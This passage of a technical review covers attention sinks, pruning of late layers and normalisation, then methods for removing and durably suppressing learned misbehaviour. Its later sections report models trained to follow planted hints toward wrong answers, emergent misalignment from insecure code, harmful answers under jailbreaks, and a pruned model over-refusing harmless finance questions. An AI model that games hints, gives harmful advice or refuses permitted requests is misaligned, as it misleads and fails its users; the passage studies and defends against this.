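Other groups have partly confirmed these results. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gates weakened sinks at both text lengths tested. It also found that sinks in longer texts were less confined to the first token, so measuring only attention to that token may miss some. In *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026), two kinds of gate lowered perplexity in small models from 6.790 to 6.759 and 6.771, averaged over two training runs. Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the reduction in sinks with models of about one million weights, which may be too small.

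### Models that use these designs

At least one very large open model now uses gates. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use linear attention, which summarises the preceding text in a memory of fixed size and so has no softmax weights to distribute. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens, but the published measurements of gates and sinks only go up to 128,000.

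Alibaba, whose researchers led the work on gates, has also reduced the number of layers in which sinks can form. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model with full attention in one of every four layers and a form of linear attention in the rest. On eight of nine benchmarks, it beat a comparable model with full attention in every layer, though the comparison doesn't show which part of the design was responsible.

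### Converting a finished model

All these models had their new parts from the start of training. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of the field, gates must be added that early, and ways to add them later with less computation are left to future research. Training gpt-oss-120b from scratch took OpenAI 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, and the 20b model took almost ten times fewer.

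In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added gates to two already trained Qwen3 models during fine-tuning on instructions and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on five benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% with gates and 73.2% without them. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.4% with gates and 77.8% without them. Shi and colleagues suggest that new gates disrupt what the model has already learned.

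The gates' starting values may matter, because gates with weights near zero start near σ(0) = 0.5 and roughly halve the output of every head before training begins. A developer could avoid this by starting with the gates almost fully open. *Heads of Security* adds a different kind of gate to gpt-oss to protect against malicious instructions hidden in text. These gates adjust the scores inside the softmax. They all start at the same value and cancel out, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

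Shi and colleagues also tested setting all or part of the first token's input to attention to zero in every layer after the massive activations appear. This comes close to converting a trained model to softmax with an added 1, although they don't describe it that way. Qwen3 computes keys and values without added constants, so an input of zero gives a key and a value of zero. The first token then has a score of 0, so it adds e⁰ = 1 to the denominator, and its zero value adds nothing to the output.

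| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on instructions | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.4% |
| First token's input fully zeroed after fine-tuning | 37.9% |
| First token's input fully zeroed during fine-tuning and afterwards | 62.2% |
| A selected 10% of the input zeroed after fine-tuning | 64.9% |

The sudden change severely damaged the model, but fine-tuning with the change in place undid more than nine tenths of the damage. A trained model can therefore learn to work largely without its old sink in these layers. However, it was no better than the ordinary model, and the recovery was less complete on school arithmetic, where accuracy was 14.6% compared with 20.3%. In that test the researchers zeroed the input in only one layer, so the conditions differed from those in training.

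Zeroing a selected tenth of the input weakened the sink and raised the average by half a point. Shi and colleagues conclude that weakening sinks is better than removing them. Without further training, the same zeroing slightly lowered all five scores of Llama-3.1-8B, so even this small benefit may not carry over to other models. For a finished model that fails on repeated words, the neuron repair is a better first choice than either kind of conversion because the repair preserves the useful sink and is easy to switch off.

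## Late layers that add little or do harm

Zeroing a few massive activations ruins a language model, but many of its late layers matter far less. Researchers have removed almost all of a late weight matrix, or many consecutive late layers, and found that the model answered some kinds of question as well as before or better.

### Keeping only the strongest parts of a matrix

The stretching factors that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned in DINOv2 also split a weight matrix into ranked parts:

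W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of W has a factor σ, an input direction v and an output direction u, and the parts are ordered from largest σ to smallest. Keeping only the first k parts gives the closest approximation to W possible with k parts.

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) pruned language models this way in *The Truth is in There* and called the method LASER. For each task, they tried pruning both MLP matrices in every layer, keeping between 1% and 90% of the parts. They chose the best version using a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest.

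The clearest gain came in GPT-J, the model in which Hase and colleagues edited facts. Keeping only the top 1% of the parts of one matrix in the last layer raised its accuracy on CounterFact from 13.1% to 24.0%. CounterFact is a collection of short factual prompts, such as one asking for a French actress's mother tongue. The test used more than 50,000 prompts, so chance can't explain a gain of that size. Llama-2-7B gained much less on the same prompts, going from 35.6% to 37.6%, and GPT-J didn't improve at all on questions that need several facts. The best layer also differed from task to task, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each task.

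Most of the newly correct answers concerned facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data. The intact model had often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the lower-ranked parts of the matrix instead, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the parts of the matrix support conflicting answers, and that this conflict produces a generic word. Removing the whole matrix also worked better than leaving it intact, but keeping the top parts worked best.

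Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, show the effect on a single prompt. After "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gives "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. LASER lowers "the" to 0.027 and raises "Spain" to 0.300. They think MLP layers tend to learn which words usually follow the previous word, while attention finds the answer that fits the earlier text.

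To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token comes before either the right answer or a fixed filler token, with equal probability. The right answer varies, and the model has to find it earlier in the sequence. The trained model gave the filler a probability of about 0.5, as it should. Without its second MLP block, it gave the right answer a probability of about 0.98.

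Whether that block does harm depends on the test. If the filler never comes next, removing the block lowers the loss from about ln 2 = 0.69 to 0.02. In the training mix the filler comes next half the time, and without the block it gets a probability of at most 0.02. The loss then rises to at least

½ × (−ln 0.98) + ½ × (−ln 0.02) = 1.97

CounterFact resembles the test without filler. GPT-J had to answer with a single token, so "the" counted as wrong even if "the centre of Spain" would have followed. LASER may therefore be partly removing a habit of phrasing that is useful elsewhere. It also raised GPT-J's perplexity on ordinary text from 4.8 to 5.0. That is an increase in loss of about 0.04, four times what the suppressing head L10H7 contributes in GPT-2 Small.

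Even on a single task, whether a developer would drop or keep parts of a matrix can depend on whether they calculate net benefit from accuracy or from loss. When GPT-J identified a person's gender from a biography, LASER raised its accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5% but also raised its loss from 3.86 to 4.20. The model ranked the right label first more often but gave it less probability on average.

### A faster search

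LASER has to run the model on the task's data once for every candidate. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, narrow the search with a quantity that takes little extra work to compute:

slope of the loss for σᵢ = uᵢᵀ G vᵢ

where G contains the slope of the loss for each individual weight, which ordinary training calculates anyway. If the loss would fall as the small σs shrink, the matrix is a good candidate for pruning. One pass over 100 labelled examples is enough to rank all the matrices, and the researchers then try only the most promising ones on the same examples. They also cut each matrix into blocks of rows and prune every block separately, because different rows may have different parts worth keeping.

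The search was up to 52 times faster than LASER's, and accuracy rose by up to 24.6 percentage points, though the fastest version kept only some of the gains. Sreeram and colleagues argue that a small number of examples is enough because adapting to a task mostly means adapting to the form of its prompts and answers. That fits the reading of LASER as a change in phrasing. If that reading is right, a developer should first check whether a clearer prompt or a few solved examples would produce the same gain without changing the weights.

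### Removing whole layers

Whole layers can be as dispensable as parts of a matrix. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Removing a layer after about the eighteenth usually changed accuracy little, and some removals raised it.

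Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed many layers at once. To choose them, they compared the running sum before and after every block of n consecutive layers:

distance = (angle between the two vectors) / 180°

They removed the block with the smallest distance and connected its neighbours directly, reasoning that removing a block that barely turns the vector would have little effect on the input to later layers. The smallest distances were mostly among the late layers, but the last layer was usually an exception and had to stay.

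After removing layers, the researchers "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. This fine-tuning can run on a single graphics processor. Accuracy on MMLU then stayed nearly level as they removed more layers, until it dropped abruptly to that of random guessing. The drop came once they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

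Healing improved MMLU scores modestly, but it greatly improved the prediction of ordinary text. Without healing, the loss rose to the level of random guessing at about the same point as MMLU collapsed, whereas with healing it rose slowly and steadily. Gromov and colleagues also tried simply removing the layers just before the final one. This did much worse than their careful choice of block before healing, but the two were close afterwards. They conclude that the brief training mainly repairs the join between the remaining layers and doesn't teach the model new knowledge.

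The steady rise in loss suggests that the removed layers contributed to the model's predictions. Removing any layers from Llama-2-70B made it worse at solving school arithmetic problems and at choosing the right continuation of a text (HellaSwag), a test on which removing a few single heads had raised other models' scores. MMLU accuracy held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so the length of the answer doesn't seem to be the problem. The researchers tentatively suggest that early layers hold most of the knowledge and late ones matter more for reasoning. A developer who tested only on MMLU would remove far too many layers from a model that has to do arithmetic.

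### Counting the cost of running a layer

A layer that hardly changes accuracy still takes time and electricity for every token. If c is the cost of running the component, in the same units as the loss, then

net benefit after costs = B − c

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents and an 80-layer model, such as Llama-2-70B, costs 1 cent per answer to run. One layer then costs about 0.0125 cents per answer, so it must raise accuracy by at least 0.125 percentage points to pay for itself. A layer that raises accuracy by 0.05 points adds 0.005 cents of value per answer, for a net loss of 0.0075 cents. If the same layer raises accuracy on arithmetic by a full point, it adds 0.1 cents of value per arithmetic answer, eight times its cost.

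Removing 32 of the 80 layers would save 0.4 cents, which makes up for a fall in accuracy of up to 4 points. Removing a third of the layers can therefore be worthwhile even if the outputs get slightly worse, whereas zeroing a few heads or neurons, as in earlier sections, saves almost nothing and is worthwhile only if the outputs improve. But a developer who wants a cheaper model can also train a small one.

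### Pruning a large model or training a small one

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, made this comparison using the Llama-3.1-8B design. They trained a 32-layer model on 200 billion tokens, removed the 16 consecutive layers whose removal raised the loss least, and continued training. They also trained the same 16-layer design from scratch and pruned Meta's released model. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

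| Tokens used to train the 16-layer model | From scratch | Pruned from the researchers' own model | Pruned from Meta's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 2.64 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| 250 billion | 2.49 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 500 billion | 2.47 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

For someone who already has the large model, pruning it is a better option than training a model from scratch. With 50 billion training tokens, pruning gives a loss of 2.54, compared with 2.64 from scratch, and an average accuracy on eight benchmarks of 64.4%, compared with 60.7%. Pruning Meta's model, which anyone can download, and training it on 50 billion tokens works almost as well as training from scratch on 250 billion.

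If the large model would have to be trained first, training the small one from scratch works better than pruning the large one. Both approaches then use 250 billion tokens, but training from scratch gives a lower loss (2.49 against 2.54) and higher accuracy (66.0% against 64.4%). Processing 2,048 tokens takes 32.9 trillion operations with the large model and 17.5 trillion with the small one. If training computation is proportional to these figures, training from scratch takes about 41% less.

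Pruning gives a head start that shrinks with further training, from 0.10 at 50 billion tokens to 0.03 or 0.04 later. It also shrinks as developers remove more. With only two of the 32 layers left, the pruned model did no better than one trained from scratch. Removing half the individual weights throughout the network kept more of what the large model had learned than removing half the layers. One such method gave an average accuracy of 68.1%, compared with 67.2% for the same sparse design trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens. But removing individual weights brought no increase in speed on the researchers' hardware, whereas removing half the layers made training 1.9 times faster.

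Removing half the layers cut the average accuracy of Meta's model from 74.0% to 35.4%, and 500 billion tokens of further training restored it only to 69.2%. That is over a thousand times as much text as Gromov and colleagues used for healing. Xu and colleagues tested only one model design, with one ordering of the data. They also left out distillation, in which the small model learns to match the large one's outputs, and say that it could narrow or close the gap in the comparison with equal total data.

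### Why late layers do so little

If a third of a model's layers can be removed with little loss on a knowledge test, training has probably made poor use of them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to pre-layer normalisation, a standard part of most language models. Before each attention or MLP block, the model rescales a copy of the running sum to a fixed size and uses it as the block's input. It then adds the block's output to the original sum, which keeps growing.

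*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version of the argument that later layers have less influence. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the sum after L layers has a length of about √L. After four layers the length is 2, and the next layer turns the sum by about 27 degrees. After 64 layers the length is 8, and another vector of length 1 turns the sum by only about 7 degrees. A late layer would have to add a much longer vector to have the same influence.

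Sun and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of the numbers in the running sum grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. When growth is close to exponential, a late layer passes on its input almost unchanged. They also trained two models with 130 million weights that differed only in where normalisation takes place. In the one that normalises the running sum after each block, the late layers mattered and the early layers were dispensable. In the same series of experiments, this older design failed to train at 250 million weights and above, so the weak late layers are a side effect of the other placement, which larger models need.

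### Scaling by depth

The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, keeps normalisation where it is and multiplies its output in layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. The fourth layer's blocks receive an input half as large as before, and the sixty-fourth layer's an eighth as large. The change adds no weights and no settings to tune. Perplexity fell at every size that Sun and colleagues tested in their main comparison:

| Weights | Training tokens | Ordinary model | With scaling |
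|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a model with 7 billion weights, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50 after 20 billion tokens. The benefit carried over to fine-tuning, where the 1-billion-weight model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 43.0% to 44.9%. Removing late layers from the smallest model now did more damage, as expected if those layers had become more useful.

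A simpler change, starting training with smaller weights in some matrices, achieved 71% and 60% of the improvement from scaling in the two smallest models, lowering perplexity to 26.04 and 20.98. Using both methods was slightly worse than scaling alone, so the researchers advise dropping the smaller starting weights. The training runs were also short, with fewer than three tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model.

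Scaling does not obviously make late layers more influential. In the simple calculation above, layer 65 adds a vector of length 1 to a sum of length 8, a ratio of 0.125. If each layer's output shrinks along with its input, layer 65 adds a vector of length only 1/√65 = 0.124. The squared length of the sum is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64 = 4.74, so its length is 2.18 and the ratio is 0.057, less than half the earlier ratio. Scaling can strengthen late layers only if the sum would otherwise grow much faster than in this calculation, or if training compensates with larger weights.

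### A test with longer training

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested the scaling on models trained for much longer. In a model with 360 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens, it lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.16. In a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens, the loss was 1.97 with scaling and 1.96 without. The scaled models' predictions also settled in earlier layers than those of ordinary models, the opposite of the intended effect.

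They had more success with a different training method. They started with a model of only four layers and repeatedly inserted four more in the middle, copying the weights of existing layers, until it reached full depth. The final model has the same architecture as the ordinary one. The table compares the 1.7-billion-parameter models and shows results for the better of two growing methods.

| | Loss | Arithmetic word problems | Artificial reasoning tasks |
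|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| Grown during training | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

On one of the reasoning tasks, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising through the last layer. Growing also made training 29% faster, because the model is shallow for much of that time. The grown models still use pre-layer normalisation, so that design can't be the only reason late layers contribute so little, and the training method must matter too.

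This may be partly because additional layers mostly repeat the same kind of work. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the layers of a deeper model correspond, in order, to those of a shallower one, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of the loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. By that rule, a model with 79 layers would have only 1.3% more of this loss than one with 80, but halving the number of layers would double it. Testing layers one at a time therefore makes each look almost worthless, even though removing many of them does real damage.

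Developers have nevertheless adopted changes to normalisation. *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, uses LayerNorm Scaling, and *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a large one, also normalises each block's output and sets that output's initial size according to the model's depth. Very deep models may need a different remedy, because in *LayerRoPE* (2026) models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary pre-normalised models kept improving up to 256. All these remedies require a new training run. Developers can instead remove late layers from a finished model and retrain it briefly to repair the join, provided they test arithmetic and the other abilities that users need.

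## Misbehaviour learned in training: which removals last

Brief further training restores much of what a language model loses when its late layers are removed. This recovery is useful for making a smaller model but a problem for removing a behaviour. Developers often keep training a model after correcting it, as do people who download its weights, and this training may bring the old behaviour back. How easily it returns depends on whether the correction removed the mechanism behind the behaviour or only kept that mechanism from affecting the output.

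### Neurons that hide an older ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained a small transformer to count letters in strings, almost always "a", and then fine-tuned it to count "b". In one version, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could answer correctly by counting "a" as before and adding one. After fine-tuning, it no longer counted "a" correctly. But if the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and made it less accurate at counting "b".

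The researchers call such neurons a "wrapper". The old counting mechanism still ran underneath, and a simple classifier could read the number of "a"s from the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning at ten times the learning rate disturbed the old mechanism more.

In this case, pruning removed the correction and exposed the old behaviour. A developer who prunes a few neurons to raise a benchmark score could accidentally do the same if those neurons suppress a behaviour that the benchmark doesn't test.

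Jain and colleagues also trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. To see how much of the ability remained, they trained the models to write twists again and compared them with a control model that had never seen any. One fine-tuned model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. The fine-tuned model reached 56% after 30 training steps and 69% after 300, while the control reached 31% and 44%. The gaps between the reported percentages suggest that each comes from only about 16 stories, so 56% and 31% would be nine stories and five. The loss is firmer evidence that some of the ability remained, because within 30 to 300 steps the fine-tuned models reached a lower loss than the control ever did.

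Testing whether a removal lasts requires a control model that never learned the behaviour, because a model can learn almost any behaviour with enough training. If the behaviour returns no faster than the control learns it, the removal is as durable as can be expected.

### Correcting a model that follows planted hints

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, planted a fault in two larger models and compared ways of correcting it. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four fifths of these included a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had named it as the answer, and the models learned to choose that option. They measured the fault by the exploit rate, which is how often a model switches to the hinted option on questions it answers correctly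 without a hint. Training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in gpt-oss-20b.

Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 other questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer, brought the rate down to 5.9%. Gradient ascent, which makes the recorded cheating answers less likely, left it at 44.7%. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, reached 6.6%. In GRPO the model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each a reward r, and training makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

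advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here a right answer earned +1 and the planted answer −1. If three of four answers are right and one follows the hint, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and the hinted one gets −1.73. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

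This is a weakness once a correction has begun to work, because the model then rarely starts a bad answer and gets little practice at abandoning one. The researchers' own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), provides that practice. They first collect cheating answers from the faulty model. During training, the model answers each question from the beginning, as in GRPO, but it also continues from a random point in a stored answer, for instance after a sentence that mentions the hint. Training changes only how the model continues, and compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point.

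PEARL lowered the exploit rate of gpt-oss-20b to 2.0% and had the highest accuracy of all the methods, at 58.7% without a hint and 55.4% with one. The corrected models answer about 115 of the test's 200 questions correctly without a hint, so the difference between 5.9% and 2.0% is about five questions per run, averaged over three runs.

He and colleagues then trained the corrected models further, either on new examples of cheating or on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning:

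| Exploit rate of gpt-oss-20b | After correction | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Ordinary reasoning data roughly doubled the rate for all three methods, so PEARL's lead in the last column comes from its lower starting point. Its lead after 500 cheating examples does too, since its rate had risen by 3.8 points and supervised fine-tuning's by 1.6. PEARL's increase was smaller only after 2,000 examples, at 19.8 points compared with 29.6 for supervised fine-tuning.

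The researchers don't report a control like the one in the story experiment, but their figures allow a similar comparison. The original gpt-oss-20b reached 70.3% after 2,000 examples, most of them showing cheating, while the corrected models in the table stayed below 37% after the same number. If the training settings were comparable, the corrected models were harder to corrupt than a model that had never had the fault. That is a better result than we would expect if the correction were only a thin wrapper.

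PEARL didn't always last longest. On Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000, the model corrected by supervised fine-tuning cheated much less than the one corrected by PEARL. He and colleagues attribute this to training data aimed directly at the hint. That can't be the full explanation, because the supervised data were also aimed at the hint in gpt-oss-20b, where PEARL lasted better. The model's size or earlier training probably matters too. GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8% and cutting accuracy without a hint to 25.1%.

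### A fault without a trigger

Some faults have no trigger, such as a hint, that is easy to put into training data. For example, fine-tuning a language model on insecure computer code can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. He et al. produced this effect in gpt-oss-20b, after which 29.5% of the model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. Because they had no trigger to target, they used 500 general safety examples to correct it.

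Supervised fine-tuning lowered the share to 3.8%, but it rose again to 14.8% after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With GRPO, the share rose from 3.2% to 6.3%, and with PEARL it stayed below 2%. Further training on ordinary reasoning didn't bring the fault back after any of these corrections.

The comparison understates GRPO's performance because both GRPO and PEARL started from a short phase of supervised fine-tuning in these runs. Without that phase, GRPO lowered the share to 0.25% and PEARL to 0.13%. When GRPO also produced as many answers per question as PEARL, its share was 1.5% after the insecure code, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. Practice at recovering from bad beginnings still helped, but by less than the main results suggest. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, which could have inflated PEARL's score, but PEARL also ranked first when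 three other models did the grading.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

All these corrections add training, and a developer could instead try to prune whatever produces the bad answers. In April 2026, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, attempted this for harmful requests, which language models learn to refuse but still answer when users get around the refusal with a jailbreak. They looked for single weights, much smaller units than heads or neurons, and scored each weight w by

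estimated rise in loss from zeroing w = −w × (slope of the loss at w)

where the loss is high if the model is unlikely to produce the harmful answer. A large positive value means that the model relies on this weight to write the answer. They also ranked the weights by their importance for ordinary tasks, and pruned only those that ranked high for harmful answers and not for ordinary ones.

Pruning about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to reduce harmful answers. Under one jailbreak, the harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's answers fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a stronger combination of jailbreaks, the pruned model still scored 0.35, down from 0.67. Pruning the same number of next-ranked weights helped less, and pruning random weights of similar size didn't reproduce the effect. Pruning weights chosen using requests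 for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for violence, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to share part of their mechanism.

The side effects were larger than one would expect from changing so few weights. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.8 to 7.1 in Llama and from 5.2 to 5.6 in Qwen2.5-14B, and both models followed instructions less well. Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The Qwen model still answered most of these questions but apologised first in 73% of its replies.

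Orgad and colleagues conclude that the pruned models can still recognise harm and reason about it, because they explain fairly well why a request is harmful once the researchers bypass their refusals. In ordinary use, however, the pruned Qwen model refused 99% of requests for such explanations, up from 1% before pruning. A developer who needs a model to help moderate content would lose that ability in practice.

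The pruning was only partly durable. Further training on a small number of harmful examples restored much of the harmful output. However, another model rated the recovered answers as less useful to someone with bad intentions than answers from unpruned models with the same training. Some of the recovered answers looked like harmful answers but had little content. The pruned weights had evidently done something that brief training didn't fully replace, but most of the underlying knowledge remained.

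The method also worked less well on models without thorough safety training. The researchers tested successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B with refusals disabled, measuring how much harmfulness they could remove without lowering the model's quiz score by more than ten points. They could remove 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 94.1% after the next stage, in which the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Whether a behaviour is concentrated enough to prune may therefore depend on earlier training.

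Pruning can also come before the training that causes a fault. Orgad and colleagues pruned weights associated with emergent misalignment and then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, dangerous sports tips or risky financial advice. The pruned models still learned the bad advice but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Concept ablation fine-tuning has a similar aim but blocks a direction in the model's activations during training instead of pruning weights.

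A small exploratory experiment from 2026 suggests that such fine-tuning can itself leave the earlier behaviour in place. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give bad medical advice answered 3 of 36 medical questions safely. With the outputs of just 17 attention heads taken from the original model, it answered 27 safely, close to the original model's 30. This repair requires running both models side by side, and the experiment did not test whether it would survive further training.

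### Removing one skill and sparing its neighbours

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove abilities from trained models with 67 million to 8 billion weights, whereas pruning for harmful answers targeted a way of responding. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, including knowledge of geography and film directors and programming in Perl. No method they tested produced a removal that both spared neighbouring skills and survived further training.

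The main method used on Perl pushes a model's internal activity on Perl code towards a random direction while holding its activity on other text in place. In all five runs, changing a single layer of Qwen3-8B this way cut the model's ability to write working Perl by more than half and kept its Python, Bash and general text within set limits. But after training on only eight examples, all five models had regained at least half of what they had lost. Eight examples can't teach a programming language, so most of the ability must still have been there.

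Changing all 36 layers produced a deeper removal but was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell slowly from 93.9% to 45.5% over 367 training steps, then dropped to 11.4% within six more. In three of five other runs, the model's Bash ability was unacceptably damaged before its Perl ability fell to the target. Adding Bash to the material the model was supposed to retain didn't help, and this happened in all five of those runs. The recipes also differed in which layers they changed and how strongly, so the number of layers may not be the only cause.

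Four methods that first locate the responsible parts, which should make removal more selective, had no clear advantage. One split the weights of Qwen3-1.7B into smaller pieces and removed those linked to particular films. Accuracy on the targeted directors fell from 90% to between 66% and 70% before the model began to forget other films. Another method removed features related to Harry Potter or Ireland from Gemma 2, and these removals withstood further training better than untargeted ones. But so did removing some randomly chosen features, so the resistance may come from how the method edits the weights rather than which features it removes.

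Proud and Fram also found that removals can look more thorough than they are when every test uses the same kind of question. After the deepest changes to one late layer, models lost much of their accuracy at ranking possible completions of a geography statement. But when they turned each completion into a yes-or-no question, the same models gave the right answer the highest probability for every fact tested.

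### Corrections that vanish on saving

A removal can also disappear without any further training. Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers but store and run the finished model in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. A change Δw to a stored weight w rounds back to nothing if

|Δw| < 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 8)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. For a weight of about 0.0123, neighbouring stored values lie 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than 0.00003 is lost. In general, changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight disappear.

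Gentle corrections consist largely of such changes. Two early attempts to remove Perl made the correct code less likely, but the effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the models during training. Saving also erased 82% of the recovery produced by the gentlest further training, but almost none of that produced by stronger training. Rounding is therefore no protection, and a developer who tests the training version may misjudge both the removal and its durability. Both comparisons also changed the precision of the calculations, so rounding the stored weights may not explain the full difference.

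The number of changes lost in saving is a poor guide to how much of their effect is lost. In eight fine-tuned versions of a smaller model, saving erased 37% to 41% of the individual changes, yet the number of harmful requests that a model complied with shifted by at most eight in 200. A developer therefore has to test the exact version that users will run. Pruning whole heads or neurons avoids the problem, since zero is the same number in both formats, but removing a direction makes many small changes to weights, and some of these could be lost in saving.

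### Starting from fresh weights

Every correction so far has started from the faulty model's weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why this makes removal difficult even under ideal conditions. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the English-only model, took about as long as the English-only model did.

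Two models can thus behave almost identically and still differ in what they are about to relearn, probably because training changes weights only while they contribute to an error. Once the outputs match, training leaves the remaining mechanisms for Korean unchanged, whereas a model with fresh weights never had any.

The third model was made by distillation. In practice, a developer has no perfect model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first suppressed Korean in the bilingual model by ordinary methods and used the result as the teacher. The distilled models relearned Korean far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the suppression still matters. In a parallel experiment on arithmetic, distillation worked less well when the teacher had lost more of the addition it was meant to keep and retained more of the multiplication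 it was meant to lose.

Distillation into a completely new model is expensive, so the researchers also tried resetting the weights only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random starting weights

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network restarts from random weights. Their main comparison used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which shrinks each weight to 40% of its value and adds a little noise. They then distilled the suppressed model into this damaged copy until the copy had regained 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the abilities to be kept, or had gone through the training data once. As α increased, the removal became more durable but the repair took longer.

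At the strongest setting, the removal lasted as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, because the teacher's outputs replace the labels for everything else. These figures come from small models in which the unwanted material was an unusually large part of the training. With Gemma-2-2B and questions on hazardous biology and computer security, the method made relearning slower but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

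The extra compute is smallest for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, because they only have to suppress the unwanted behaviour first. A developer who wants to keep the model the same size has to weigh the extra compute against the chance that someone will train the fault back in.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

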